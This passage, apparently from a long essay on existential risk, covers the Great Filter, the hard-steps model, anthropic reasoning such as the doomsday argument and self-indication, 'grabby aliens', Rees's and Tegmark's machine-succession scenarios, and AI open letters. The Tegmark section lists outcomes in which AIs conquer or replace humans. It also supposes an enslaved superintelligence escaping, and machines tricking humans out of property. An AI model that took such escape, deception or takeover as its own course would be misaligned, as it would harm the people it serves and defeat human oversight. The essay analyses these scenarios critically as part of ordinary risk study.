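| 1 | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
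| 5 | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |

Nearly every attempt fails. In the rare successes, the hardest lock takes no longer on average than the one before it, because an attempt succeeds only if both open early. The time left over at the end also averages 0.24 hours. Similarly, on planets where intelligence evolved in time, the hard steps should be spaced at roughly equal intervals, however difficult each one is.

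Hanson found such a pattern in the fossil record, with a typical interval of about 300 million years, and estimated seven to nine hard steps. In *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) explain how these steps could account for the whole filter. If each of nine steps normally takes 30 billion years, the chance of completing one in 300 million years is about 1 per cent. If the chances of a suitable planet and of a civilization avoiding self-destruction are also 1 per cent each, the product of the 11 factors is 1 in 10^22, or one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

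Hanson chose factors of 1 per cent to produce that match, so it is not evidence. The match also leaves humanity's chance of survival almost undetermined, because lowering each of the other ten factors from 1 per cent to 0.63 per cent would explain the same empty sky even if every civilization survived.

In 2025 Mills, Macalady and colleagues challenged the model itself in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They proposed that there may have been no hard steps. A step that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out, or its first occurrence may have changed conditions in a way that prevented it from happening again. Evolution could then have been slow because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for complex life, not because the steps were improbable, and humans would have appeared roughly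 when conditions first made that possible. Large animals need plenty of oxygen, for example, and Wilman and colleagues date near-modern levels to only about 400 million years ago.

If that is right, p is larger than Hanson thought, and by his multiplication q must be smaller. The result is therefore discouraging for humanity, though it encourages people who search for aliens. But Mills and colleagues offered an alternative explanation of the timing and did not measure p, which could still be small if life begins very rarely or planets seldom stay habitable long enough. Wilman and colleagues describe one such possibility, the "Gaian bottleneck", in which a young planet soon becomes uninhabitable unless life takes hold quickly and helps to regulate the climate. That would put the filter back in the past without any hard evolutionary steps.

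### What happens when the guesses become ranges

Most versions of the Drake equation use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this practice creates the paradox because it treats wild guesses as certain.

They began with a toy case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilization. Set each factor to 0.1 and the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is

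(1 − 10^-9)^(10^11) ≈ e^-100 ≈ 3.7 × 10^-44

If each factor were exactly 0.1, the average number of civilizations would be 100 and an empty galaxy would be all but impossible. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely, both averages would stay the same. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21.45 per cent of cases, because several low factors in the same draw are enough to leave no civilizations. The median was only about nine, while a few draws produced thousands of civilizations and pulled up the average.

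They then applied the method to the Drake equation itself. Published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Randomly combining published values for the separate factors gave an average of 53 million civilizations, but also a 30 per cent chance that N is below one. So even an optimistic field's estimates, taken together, imply a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

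For their main result, Sandberg and colleagues set their own ranges. They let L vary from 100 to 10 billion years, and the share of living planets that evolve intelligence from 0.001 to 1. The widest range by far was for the origin of life. They calculated the share of suitable planets on which life appears as

fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

where λ is the rate at which life starts in a given volume of suitable chemicals, V is that volume, and t is the time available. Estimates of t differ by a factor of about 1,000, and estimates of V by 20 orders of magnitude or more. For λ there is almost nothing to go on, because nobody knows how the first self-copying chemistry arose. Sandberg and colleagues gave λVt a median of one origin per planet, which is generous to life, and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

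The average of N was 27 million and the median was 0.32. There was a 52 per cent chance of fewer than one expected civilization per galaxy, and a 38 per cent chance of fewer than one in 10 billion galaxies, which would make humanity alone in the observable universe. These figures describe what people should have expected before looking for aliens and seeing none.

The 38 per cent figure depends heavily on the standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With that spread, the chance that life starts on fewer than one suitable planet in 10^20 is about 34 per cent. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, it would be about 1 in 30,000. Sandberg and colleagues defend the wide range with the example of proteins. A medium-sized protein would need more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to find its folded shape by random search. Evolved proteins have a shortcut, but the chemistry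 before evolution would have needed a different one, and biologists do not know how easy that was to find. The early appearance of life on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems for life starting easily, since planets where life began late might never have had time to produce observers.

### Why the silence points to the origin of life

Sandberg and colleagues next used Bayes' rule to update these estimates on the failure to find aliens. They considered four versions of this evidence, some much stronger than others.

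| Observation assumed | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance of being alone in the observable universe | Median share of planets with life | Median L in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| Nothing at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| Nobody within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 in a million | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide civilizations in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^-19 | 900,000 |
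| Nobody has settled this part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^-38 | 1 million |

The silence of the sky drastically lowers the estimate of how often life begins but hardly changes the estimate of L. As a simplified example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that life is rare enough to explain the silence by itself, and an independent 5 per cent chance that civilizations are short-lived enough to do so. Given the silence, the chance that life is rare rises to 95 per cent, while the chance that civilizations are short-lived rises only to about 10 per cent. If biologists were instead 99 per cent sure that life is common, the same silence would raise the chance that civilizations are short-lived from 5 per cent to 84 per cent.

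The conclusion that humanity need not worry therefore fails if scientists learn enough about the past. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the silence would become a real warning if the combined uncertainty about the past factors fell below about seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars that arose independently would remove most of the uncertainty about how life starts, which is why their result is compatible with Bostrom's fear. The conclusion also fails if fc, the share of intelligent species that become detectable, is as uncertain as the origin of life. If aliens are present but telescopes cannot recognize them, all the numbers move back towards the first row.

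The last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks. The formula behind it uses N/L, the rate at which civilizations appear, and L cancels out of that ratio, so the calculation could not have changed the estimate of L, whatever the sky looked like. A danger that kills civilizations before they settle the stars would have to be included in fc instead, but Sandberg and colleagues allowed fc to vary only from 0.01 to 1. Someone who thinks the chance of surviving advanced technology could be one in two or one in a trillion would get a gloomier answer from the same method.

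### Alone and responsible, or warned

Max Tegmark reached a similar view of the silence with a shorter argument. As Sandberg and colleagues summarize it, he treated the typical distance between civilizations as unknown, with each power of ten as likely as the next. If there is nobody else in this galaxy, the distance is probably more than 10^21 metres. The edge of the observable universe is at about 10^27 metres, only six powers of ten farther, and there are endless larger powers beyond it. The nearest civilization is therefore probably too far away for us ever to see.

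The result depends on where the list of possible distances stops. If it stops at 10^100 metres, the chance that the neighbours are within view is 6 in 79, or about 8 per cent. If it stops at 10^40, the chance is 6 in 19, or 32 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues consider their own method an improvement because it uses current biological knowledge instead of assuming ignorance.

Tegmark concluded from the lack of any sign of alien civilizations that humans may be the only beings able to bring the universe to life, and so are wholly responsible for its future. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) used the same silence as a way for intelligence analysts to think about dangers that people create for themselves. Both writers want more attention paid to those dangers, but for different reasons. For Tegmark, the silence means that nobody else would use the cosmic endowment if humanity died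 out, which makes extinction a greater loss but no more likely. For Bailey and Garrett, it suggests that the danger is great. An advocate who uses both arguments at full strength counts the same evidence twice, because the fewer civilizations have ever arisen in the galaxy, the fewer dead ones there are to learn from.

### Treating one's own existence as evidence

The doomsday argument, which Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed, predicts a short future for humanity without relying on any claim about aliens. It treats a person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. About 100 billion have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and the smaller total has a prior probability of 1 per cent. Being roughly the 100 billionth human is 1,000 times more probable if the total is 200 billion. The odds of the smaller total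 therefore rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91 per cent.

The EA Forum post *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument* sets out a simpler version. In this version, a person has a 5 per cent chance of being among the first 5 per cent of all humans, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the total number of humans will be less than 20 times the number so far, or two trillion people. If this is sound, the enormous future that the cosmic case describes is very unlikely. The post adds that an AI could reason the same way about its own early place among AIs. Hanson thought such arguments deserved some attention, but he relied on the filter instead because the doomsday argument depends much more on its other assumptions.

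The most disputed of these is the random draw, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Its main rival is the self-indication assumption, under which a person should give more weight to possible worlds that contain more people. If a fair coin flip determines whether two people are created (heads) or one (tails), this rival assumption implies that someone who knows only this, and that they exist, should think heads twice as likely as tails. Many philosophers reject that and say the odds are still even. In the doomsday argument, the self-indication assumption gives the world with 200 trillion people 1,000 times the weight of the other, which exactly cancels the pessimistic factor of 1,000.

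In her 2010 post *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*, Katja Grace argued that the self-indication assumption (SIA), which is used to counter the doomsday argument, also makes it more likely that the Great Filter is ahead of humanity. She imagined three planets, three stages of life, and three equally likely places for the filter. Humanity is at the middle stage, and in every case exactly one planet reaches the last stage.

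| Where the filter is | Planets reaching stages 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Planets at humanity's stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 3 |

Weighting the three worlds by their inhabitants gives odds of 3:5:7. Knowing that humanity is at the middle stage changes the odds to 1:1:3, so the chance that the filter lies ahead rises from 33 per cent before weighting to 60 per cent. With a million planets instead of three, the odds would be 1:1:1,000,000.

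In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace asks why the self-indication assumption defeats one doomsday argument but creates another. In the original argument, only the length of the future varies, and the extra weight the assumption gives to a long future cancels the argument's penalty against it. In the filter version, the number of planets at humanity's stage also varies. The assumption favours worlds with many such planets, and if there are many, the absence of visible alien civilisations means that almost none get further.

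Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, compared three principles of anthropic reasoning, at most one of which can be correct, and found that all of them can raise the estimated probability of extinction. The self-sampling assumption does so less reliably, because its answer depends on who counts as someone a person could have been, which might be only humans or might include earlier and later kinds of creature.

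The self-indication assumption overwhelms Sandberg and colleagues' finding that there is a good chance life is extremely rare, because it gives a world with 10^30 times fewer civilizations 10^30 times less weight. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* makes this point, then uses the same assumption against Grace's argument. A civilization that got past the filter could run vast numbers of simulations of people in humanity's position. Such a world would contain even more observers like us than a world full of doomed planets, so the assumption would favour the view that we live in a simulation over the view that we face a filter.

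*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's three-planet model leaves out time. Humans know roughly how old the galaxy is. A civilization that arose soon after its galaxy formed would expect an empty sky even if no civilization was ever destroyed, but one that arose after a trillion years and saw an empty sky would have good reason to suspect a filter. The objection weakens the model, but only to a limited extent, because many planets are billions of years older than the Earth.

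Grace's sums are correct, but the rule behind them, self-indication, is disputed. People ought to be suspicious of a rule that can produce near-certainty about distant planets from the fact that someone exists. One reader of her blog joked that it also proves each solar system had a long series of civilizations. Until philosophers agree on a rule, the filter argument for a high risk of extinction is only as strong as a person's confidence in self-indication or a similar rule.

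### Whether AI could be the late filter

Readers who accept Grace's conclusion still have little reason to think AI is the filter, since a hostile AI that spread between the stars would be visible. A commenter on *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of her thesis, argued that if self-indication is right, people should worry more about dangers that could be the filter, and AI becomes "less of a concern relative to other existential risks". A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* wrote that a late filter other than AI would imply some unidentified danger far more likely than an uncontrolled intelligence explosion.

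AI could still be the filter if it perished along with its makers, never left home or stayed hidden. Wilman and colleagues discuss one hidden version, "deadly probes", in which self-copying machines from an old civilization hide throughout the galaxy and destroy young civilizations. They report that it fits all the evidence and has received remarkably little attention. However, Hanson had argued in 1998 that machines able to reach every star would do better to settle there, since that would give them more probes and leave less for rivals. If such probes exist, making human AI safe would not remove the danger, because it comes from another civilization's AI.

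An AI disaster that destroyed nine in ten civilizations would supply only one of the 22 powers of ten that Hanson needs for the filter. He made the same point about war and ecological collapse, noting that even if only one world in a million escaped them, most of the filter would remain unexplained.

### Civilizations that expand fast

Some researchers have replaced the steps of the filter with models of how civilizations would fill space. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) describes the basic picture as a sphere of settlement that grows at high speed and takes in every galaxy it reaches. This expansion does not require a shared plan, as long as the settlers of each galaxy, whether people or machines, have their own reason to move on to the next.

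*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses such a model to explain why humans exist so soon. If intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance that it has evolved by time t grows as t^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear far in the future, and humanity looks strangely early. The paper proposes that "loud" aliens, who expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, set a deadline for new civilizations. Once loud aliens have filled the universe, no new civilization can arise in an empty region, so any civilization that sees an empty sky must have arisen before then.

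Their model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, how often loud civilizations appear, and how fast they expand. They estimated that loud aliens already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that humanity could meet them in 200 million to two billion years. In the model, we don't see them because they expand almost as fast as the light they emit. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A share of that size would give humanity at most about 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord thought reachable.

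The model also bears on humanity's chances of survival. Suppose that loud civilizations start out as quiet ones at humanity's stage. Hanson and colleagues calculated that even one other quiet civilization would have existed at some time in this galaxy only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 become loud. Humanity is then either the only civilization the Milky Way has produced or one of a group that almost never expands.

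All of this assumes that the evolution of humans required hard steps. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were none, humans may not be early, and no deadline is needed to explain their timing. Ivliev's proposed quiet probes would contradict another premise, that expansion visibly changes a region, though the model would still limit how many civilizations reach the expansion stage.

In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), Olson and Ord asked what a survey of distant galaxies would reveal about humanity's prospects if it found no expanding civilizations, one, or several. They combined each result with the self-indication assumption. By itself, the assumption lowers estimates of both the chance that a civilization like humanity's survives to expand and the top speed of expansion. For instance, if a tenth as many civilizations expand,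 the universe has room for ten times as many at humanity's stage before it fills up, and the assumption gives that possibility ten times the weight.

Survey results can undo part of this shift. Even finding nothing provides evidence about expansion speed, because astronomers would be more likely to see a slow frontier before it arrived. The answer still depends on the choice of rule. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that Hanson and colleagues implicitly used the self-sampling assumption, while Olson and Ord used the self-indication assumption. Ord also co-wrote the 2018 paper, which used neither and found that the silence provides very little evidence about whether humanity will survive.

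## Scenarios of a future after humans

Martin Rees and Max Tegmark have written the best-known scenarios in which machines inherit the cosmos. Rees describes one future he thinks likely, while Tegmark describes twelve possible futures and asks readers which they would prefer.

### Rees's case for a machine future

Rees (2015) wrote in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of living brains, and that humans may already be close to the maximum. He argued that no such limits constrain computers. Landauer and Lloyd showed that computers do have physical limits, but these are so far beyond what a brain can do that his argument still holds.

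He then notes that the Sun has about six billion years of fuel left, a millionth of which is 6,000 years. On that scale, it makes almost no difference whether machines overtake people in 50 years or 500. Either way, organic intelligence would be a brief phase before a much longer age of machines, if the machines last.

Machines are also better suited to deep space. They don't need air or water, as people do, and might prefer weightlessness for building large structures. Futurism's *Eminent Astrophysicist Issues a Dire Warning on AI and Alien Life* quotes Rees's prediction that travel beyond the solar system will be "a post-human enterprise", because the journeys are too long for mortal bodies. In *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees expected the shift to post-humans to begin with settlers on Mars. They would be beyond the reach of regulators on Earth, and the hostile planet would give them strong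 reasons to alter their genes, add machine parts or even download themselves into computers.

Rees disagrees with the assumption, made by many people who discuss the Fermi paradox, that posthumans would spread aggressively. Natural selection favoured aggression in animals, but posthumans would design their own successors, a process he calls "secular intelligent design" in *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*. These successors might choose quiet, contemplative lives.

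This is the weakest step, because selection still acts on designed machines. If machines copy themselves, and some copies tend to expand more than others, the expansive ones will eventually occupy most of the available space, whatever their designers intended. Quiet machines would stay quiet for a billion years only if they copied their goals almost perfectly or if something restrained the copies that deviated.

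Rees concludes that any aliens we detect will probably be machines. Suppose a biological civilization is detectable for 5,000 years and its machines for a billion years. If every civilization leaves such machines, the odds are 200,000 to 1 that astronomers will find machines first. If only one civilization in 100 does, the odds are still 2,000 to 1. But if the machines are also 10,000 times harder to detect, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of finding living creatures first. Machines that are hard to detect would help explain why we have found no aliens, but the harder they are to detect, the weaker the case for Rees's conclusion.

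### How his wording changed

Rees later shortened his estimate of how long the transition would take. In 2015 he told the Cheltenham Science Festival that machines would quite likely be the dominant intelligence "within a few centuries" (Knapton, 2015, *Astronomer Royal*). In the 2023 Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, he and the astrophysicist Mario Livio wrote that it might be "only one or two more centuries" before machines overtake or transcend humans.

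But he did not become steadily more certain. In 2015 he wrote that machine culture would extend far into the future. In *Why extraterrestrial intelligence is more likely to be artificial than biological* (The Conversation, 2021), he wrote that AI "may even be able to evolve" for billions of years. The 2023 article says that machine intelligence "might then persist". His editorial for the SETI League, on a page last updated in October 2024, contains almost the same sentence, but with "will" in place of "might". This is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because the editorial may be older than the update and Livio may have preferred the more cautious word.

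His views on expansion and consciousness changed more. In 2015 he imagined machines spreading far beyond the Earth, but by 2023 he stressed that they need not expand at all. He also wrote in 2015 that people would have no more reason to dismiss capable robots as zombies, beings with no inner life, than to dismiss one another. The 2023 article treats machine consciousness as an open question on which the value of the whole future depends.

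He has also described two different fates for people on Earth. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (2015), he thought it likely that machines would "gain dominance on Earth". In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he found it more plausible that people here would continue as humans, with some setbacks, while life beyond the Earth redesigned itself. In this scenario, machines would take over only places where people could hardly live, and nobody would have to die.

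### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The fifth chapter of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) covers the next 10,000 years. The table groups his outcomes by who holds control, using the short descriptions from Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017). "Uploads" are people whose minds run on computers.

| Who holds control | Outcome | What happens | Do humans survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single ruler | Libertarian Utopia | Property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences | Yes |
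| No single ruler | Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live peacefully without property, on a guaranteed income | Yes |
| A superintelligence | Benevolent Dictator | It openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Yes |
| A superintelligence | Protector God | It secretly helps people while letting them feel in control | Yes |
| A superintelligence | Gatekeeper | It interferes only to prevent a second superintelligence, which halts technological progress for ever | Yes |
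| A superintelligence | Zookeeper | It keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Some |
| AIs | Conquerors | They get rid of humans by a method nobody understands | No |
| AIs | Descendants | They replace humans, who regard them as worthy heirs | No |
| Humans | Enslaved God | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill | Yes |
| Humans | 1984 | A surveillance state bans some AI research | Yes |
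| Humans | Reversion | People return to a life without modern technology, in the style of the Amish | Yes |
| Nobody | Self-Destruction | War or engineered disease kills everyone before superintelligence arrives | No |

At least some humans survive in nine of the twelve scenarios. Because Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes lost potential, Gatekeeper, 1984 and Reversion could all count as existential catastrophes even if everyone lives comfortably. The Descendants scenario might not count, even though every human is gone, because the machines would be intelligent life that began on Earth.

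Some of these outcomes could turn into others. An enslaved god might escape and become a conqueror. In the libertarian version, the most capable machines would have the means and a motive to take property from ordinary humans or trick them out of it, and those humans might not survive long without it.

*Life 3.0* groups outcomes by whether humans or machines are in charge, but which humans are in charge also matters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sorts forecasts into dominance, extinction and replacement. Under the dominance doctrine, the first government or company to build sufficiently advanced AI could disable everyone else's defences at little risk to itself. That would be *Life 3.0*'s Enslaved God scenario with a single owner, and most people would have no more control than if a machine were in charge. The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will take over much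 of people's work without causing human extinction.

### A hidden protector and a graceful exit

In the Protector God scenario, a nearly all-powerful AI makes people as happy as it can without letting them notice, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. It could not cure every disease overnight without revealing itself, and many people would die during even a short delay to stay hidden. The scenario also separates being free from feeling free. Someone who cares only about how life feels should prefer the hidden protector to an equally kind open dictator, but someone who wants people to govern themselves should dislike both, and may find the hidden one worse because nobody can object to a ruler they don't know about.

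In the Descendants scenario, AIs replace humans gently, and people feel as proud of them as parents do of a child who surpasses them. Tegmark imagined families raising lovable robot children while a one-child policy shrinks the human population. If each generation is half the size of the last, eight billion people would dwindle to one person in about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. Nobody dies violently, and each generation may be happier than the one before.

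The two scenarios also use the cosmic endowment differently. By Newberry's estimates, biological people could live 10^45 lives across the affectable universe, and digital minds 10^54. Suppose that a hidden protector let humans settle every reachable galaxy, and let c be the chance that the machine descendants are conscious. Someone who simply adds up expected lives should choose the descendants if

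c × 10^54 > 10^45, or c > 1 in a billion

Few people would accept human extinction in exchange for a one in a billion chance that humanity's successors can feel anything. Anyone who refuses must reject either adding up the value of lives or multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values, and the best-known arguments based on the size of the future rely on both.

### The readers' survey

In August 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded and leads, posted a survey to accompany the book. It asked whether people wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of the twelve outcomes they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 respondents as charts. The institute planned to update the charts regularly, so the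 ranking of the outcomes could change.

The Future of Life Institute put the survey on its website, where anyone could take it, and Kumar (2017) invited subscribers to fill it in through the *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*. According to the institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), the survey drew over 50,000 people in 2017, though this may include visitors who did not answer.

The survey's 14,866 respondents chose to take part, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 0.8 percentage points, does not apply. People who follow an institute concerned with dangerous technology, or who have just bought a book about superintelligence, probably differ from the public in what they know and fear. The results page also displayed the current results above an invitation to take the survey, so later respondents could see which outcomes were popular before they chose. Some of the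 outcomes also had loaded names, such as "Enslaved God" and "1984".

The survey therefore records what interested readers preferred after a short introduction to the options. It can't show what most people want, and it had no question about which of the twelve outcomes was most likely.

### Whether machine successors would be a loss

Rees often describes succession as a continuation of evolution. In an interview excerpted by The Marginalian (2017), he said that human culture now drives evolution, so people might make a post-human intelligence. He hoped such successors would understand the world better. In his Christmas message, he suggested that humans could have "special cosmic significance" for starting the change to silicon-based and potentially immortal beings.

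Rees wrote that extinction would rule out an open-ended post-human future as well as trillions of future people. This view gives him a strong reason to prevent a disaster that leaves nothing behind, but a much weaker one to stop machines from taking humanity's place. *Martin Rees*, an episode of a podcast about "worthy successors", goes further and presents him as believing that the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a more diverse and potent future, not losing the human species. Those are the words of the host, Daniel Faggella, who is open to machines replacing humanity, so they may overstate what Rees thinks.

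People who welcome succession by machines have serious arguments. Every generation gives way to the next, and no species lasts for ever. If a life matters because of what it is like to live it, it should make no difference whether the mind runs on cells or silicon. Machines might be the only way for anything of humanity to reach other stars. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found four speakers who argued that AI could carry life from Earth, or its legacy, beyond the planet. One version is a time capsule of human knowledge and DNA that would outlast a catastrophe.

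The appeal to evolution adds little to these arguments. Evolution produced parasites as well as humans, and the fact that one kind of creature tends to replace another does not make the replacement good. The comparison with children is better, but most parents hope for grandchildren and don't expect the whole family to die out.

Tegmark's objection is about consciousness. In the last chapter of *Life 3.0*, he argued that conscious beings give the universe its meaning, so a universe filled with unconscious machines would have none, whatever they built or discovered. Rees and Livio similarly wrote that the post-human future would seem "rather bleak" if the machines were zombies, but that people should welcome the machines' dominance if they were conscious. Rees and Tegmark differ mostly in emphasis on this question.

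No one has a test for consciousness. Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, believes machines are already conscious and that humanity is "toast" unless it gets on their side. Dougan, who attributes the absence of visible alien civilizations to falling birth rates, is sure that machines will never be conscious. A mistake in either direction could be terrible. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes a scenario in which people revere AI as humanity's rightful successor and devote resources to it at human expense, which would be a pointless sacrifice if the AI felt nothing. In another scenario, people believe AI is conscious and treat it as they treat farmed animals.

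Other opponents of succession would object even if the machines were certainly conscious. A conscious machine could be miserable, cruel or obsessed with something worthless. People now alive have an interest in not dying, and most have not agreed to hand over the future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that ideas of AI succession have gradually gained momentum, and treats their spread as a way humanity could lose control of its goals. A superintelligence would not have to seize control that people gave up willingly. One early case was Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion around an AI godhead.

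Another worry is that someone might act on the idea violently. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists reasons people might want everyone dead, including a wish to give AI a "fresh start" without humanity's flaws. This risk is a good reason to watch how the idea spreads, but it does not refute supporters such as Faggella, who oppose the destruction of humans.

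The dispute also affects how researchers classify disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classifies human extinction as an existential catastrophe on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. Anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification. For example, they might require that the successors remember human history, share some human values, or have replaced people only with human consent. Descendants could meet all three conditions, but Conquerors would fail the consent condition.

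Even people who would welcome conscious successors have a strong reason to wait until they know that the successors are conscious. A delay of 1,000 years would put hardly any of the reachable galaxies out of range. The greater danger is that another disaster might end civilization first. If the risk of that is 0.1 per cent per century, it comes to about 1 per cent over 1,000 years. That risk is worth taking to avoid replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing, unless someone is already about 99 per cent sure that the machines would feel. Waiting is harder to defend if the background risk is much higher.

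### How far scenarios count as evidence

Scenarios can expose choices that a general argument hides. Comparing Benevolent Dictator, Protector God and Enslaved God, for example, shows readers who want "safe superintelligence" that they also have to decide who should be in charge. Scenarios can also test preferences if the writer changes one feature at a time. Someone who accepts Descendants only when the machines are conscious learns that their objection is to the lack of consciousness. If they reject it either way, they care about something else, perhaps the survival of the human species. Tegmark intended this use, since he urged readers to ask what they want to happen instead of what will happen.

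Scenarios can also help astronomers decide which technosignatures to look for. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) develops ten possible futures for technology on Earth and works out what each would look like from far away. In one of them, "Ouroboros", oligarchs take power after an AI catastrophe and strip the Earth of its resources until the next collapse. The scenarios are useful even if none of them happens, because their purpose is to widen the search.

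These scenarios do not come with probabilities, so the survival of humans in nine of Tegmark's twelve outcomes does not mean they have a 75 per cent chance. He could have split Conquerors into separate scenarios for viruses, drones and poisoned air without making conquest any more likely. His list also leaves out outcomes that nobody has thought of, which may be the most likely of all in a future shaped by minds far beyond human ability.

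Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. For Descendants to happen, someone must build superintelligence, AIs must gain control, they must decide to replace people, they must do it gently, and people must come to see them as worthy heirs. If each step has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to rate the likelihood of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group was asked about the break alone, and another about the break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher ratings, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

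Rees also warned in his Christmas message that "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable." This is a reason not to dismiss machine succession just because a future without humans is unfamiliar, but it does not support his estimate of one or two centuries, for which he gave no calculation. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, Rees (2015) also admitted that scientists are "rotten forecasters", and often worse than science fiction writers.

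## Where the framing appears in open letters, essays and company statements

Rees and Tegmark described their machine futures in books and magazines, for readers interested in the distant future. Both also signed a January 2015 open letter on AI research that does not mention the distant future. The three best-known appeals since then do not mention it either. Cosmic language is more common in documents by people who run AI companies, some of whom use it as a reason to build faster.

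### Four appeals for action

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed a conference in Puerto Rico. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first to sign (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). The signatories asked for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". They hoped AI might help to end disease and poverty, and they described the dangers only as "potential pitfalls", so the letter mentions neither extinction nor humanity's future in space. The phrase "long-term" occurs once, in the name of an earlier panel.

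Many of the people who developed the modern cosmic case signed the letter, including Bostrom, Ord, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Grace. So did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later cited in *The Adolescence of Technology* as someone who thinks AI has no source of rebellious impulses. Bostrom and LeCun could both support research on reliable AI, though they would have had more trouble agreeing on a letter about superintelligence and the future of the galaxies.

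In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its tone is much more alarmed, with warnings about propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". Its broadest statement, taken from an earlier set of guidelines called the Asilomar AI Principles, is that advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth". The notes list a dozen works on the risks of AI. Two of them, *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0*, contain the cosmic argument, but readers don't need it to understand the letter.

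Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories, who included Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wanted the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. That wording implicitly departs from Parfit and Bostrom, who considered extinction far worse than any catastrophe with survivors because nobody would be left to rebuild.

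In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the statement's introductory note, which lists concerns from "human economic obsolescence" to lost freedoms, national security risks and "even potential human extinction".

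| Appeal | What the signatories wanted | Gravest danger named | Space or other civilizations? | The far future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research on robust and beneficial AI | Unspecified "pitfalls" | No | No |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months | Loss of control of civilization | No | No |
| May 2023 | Global priority for the risk of extinction | Extinction | No | No |
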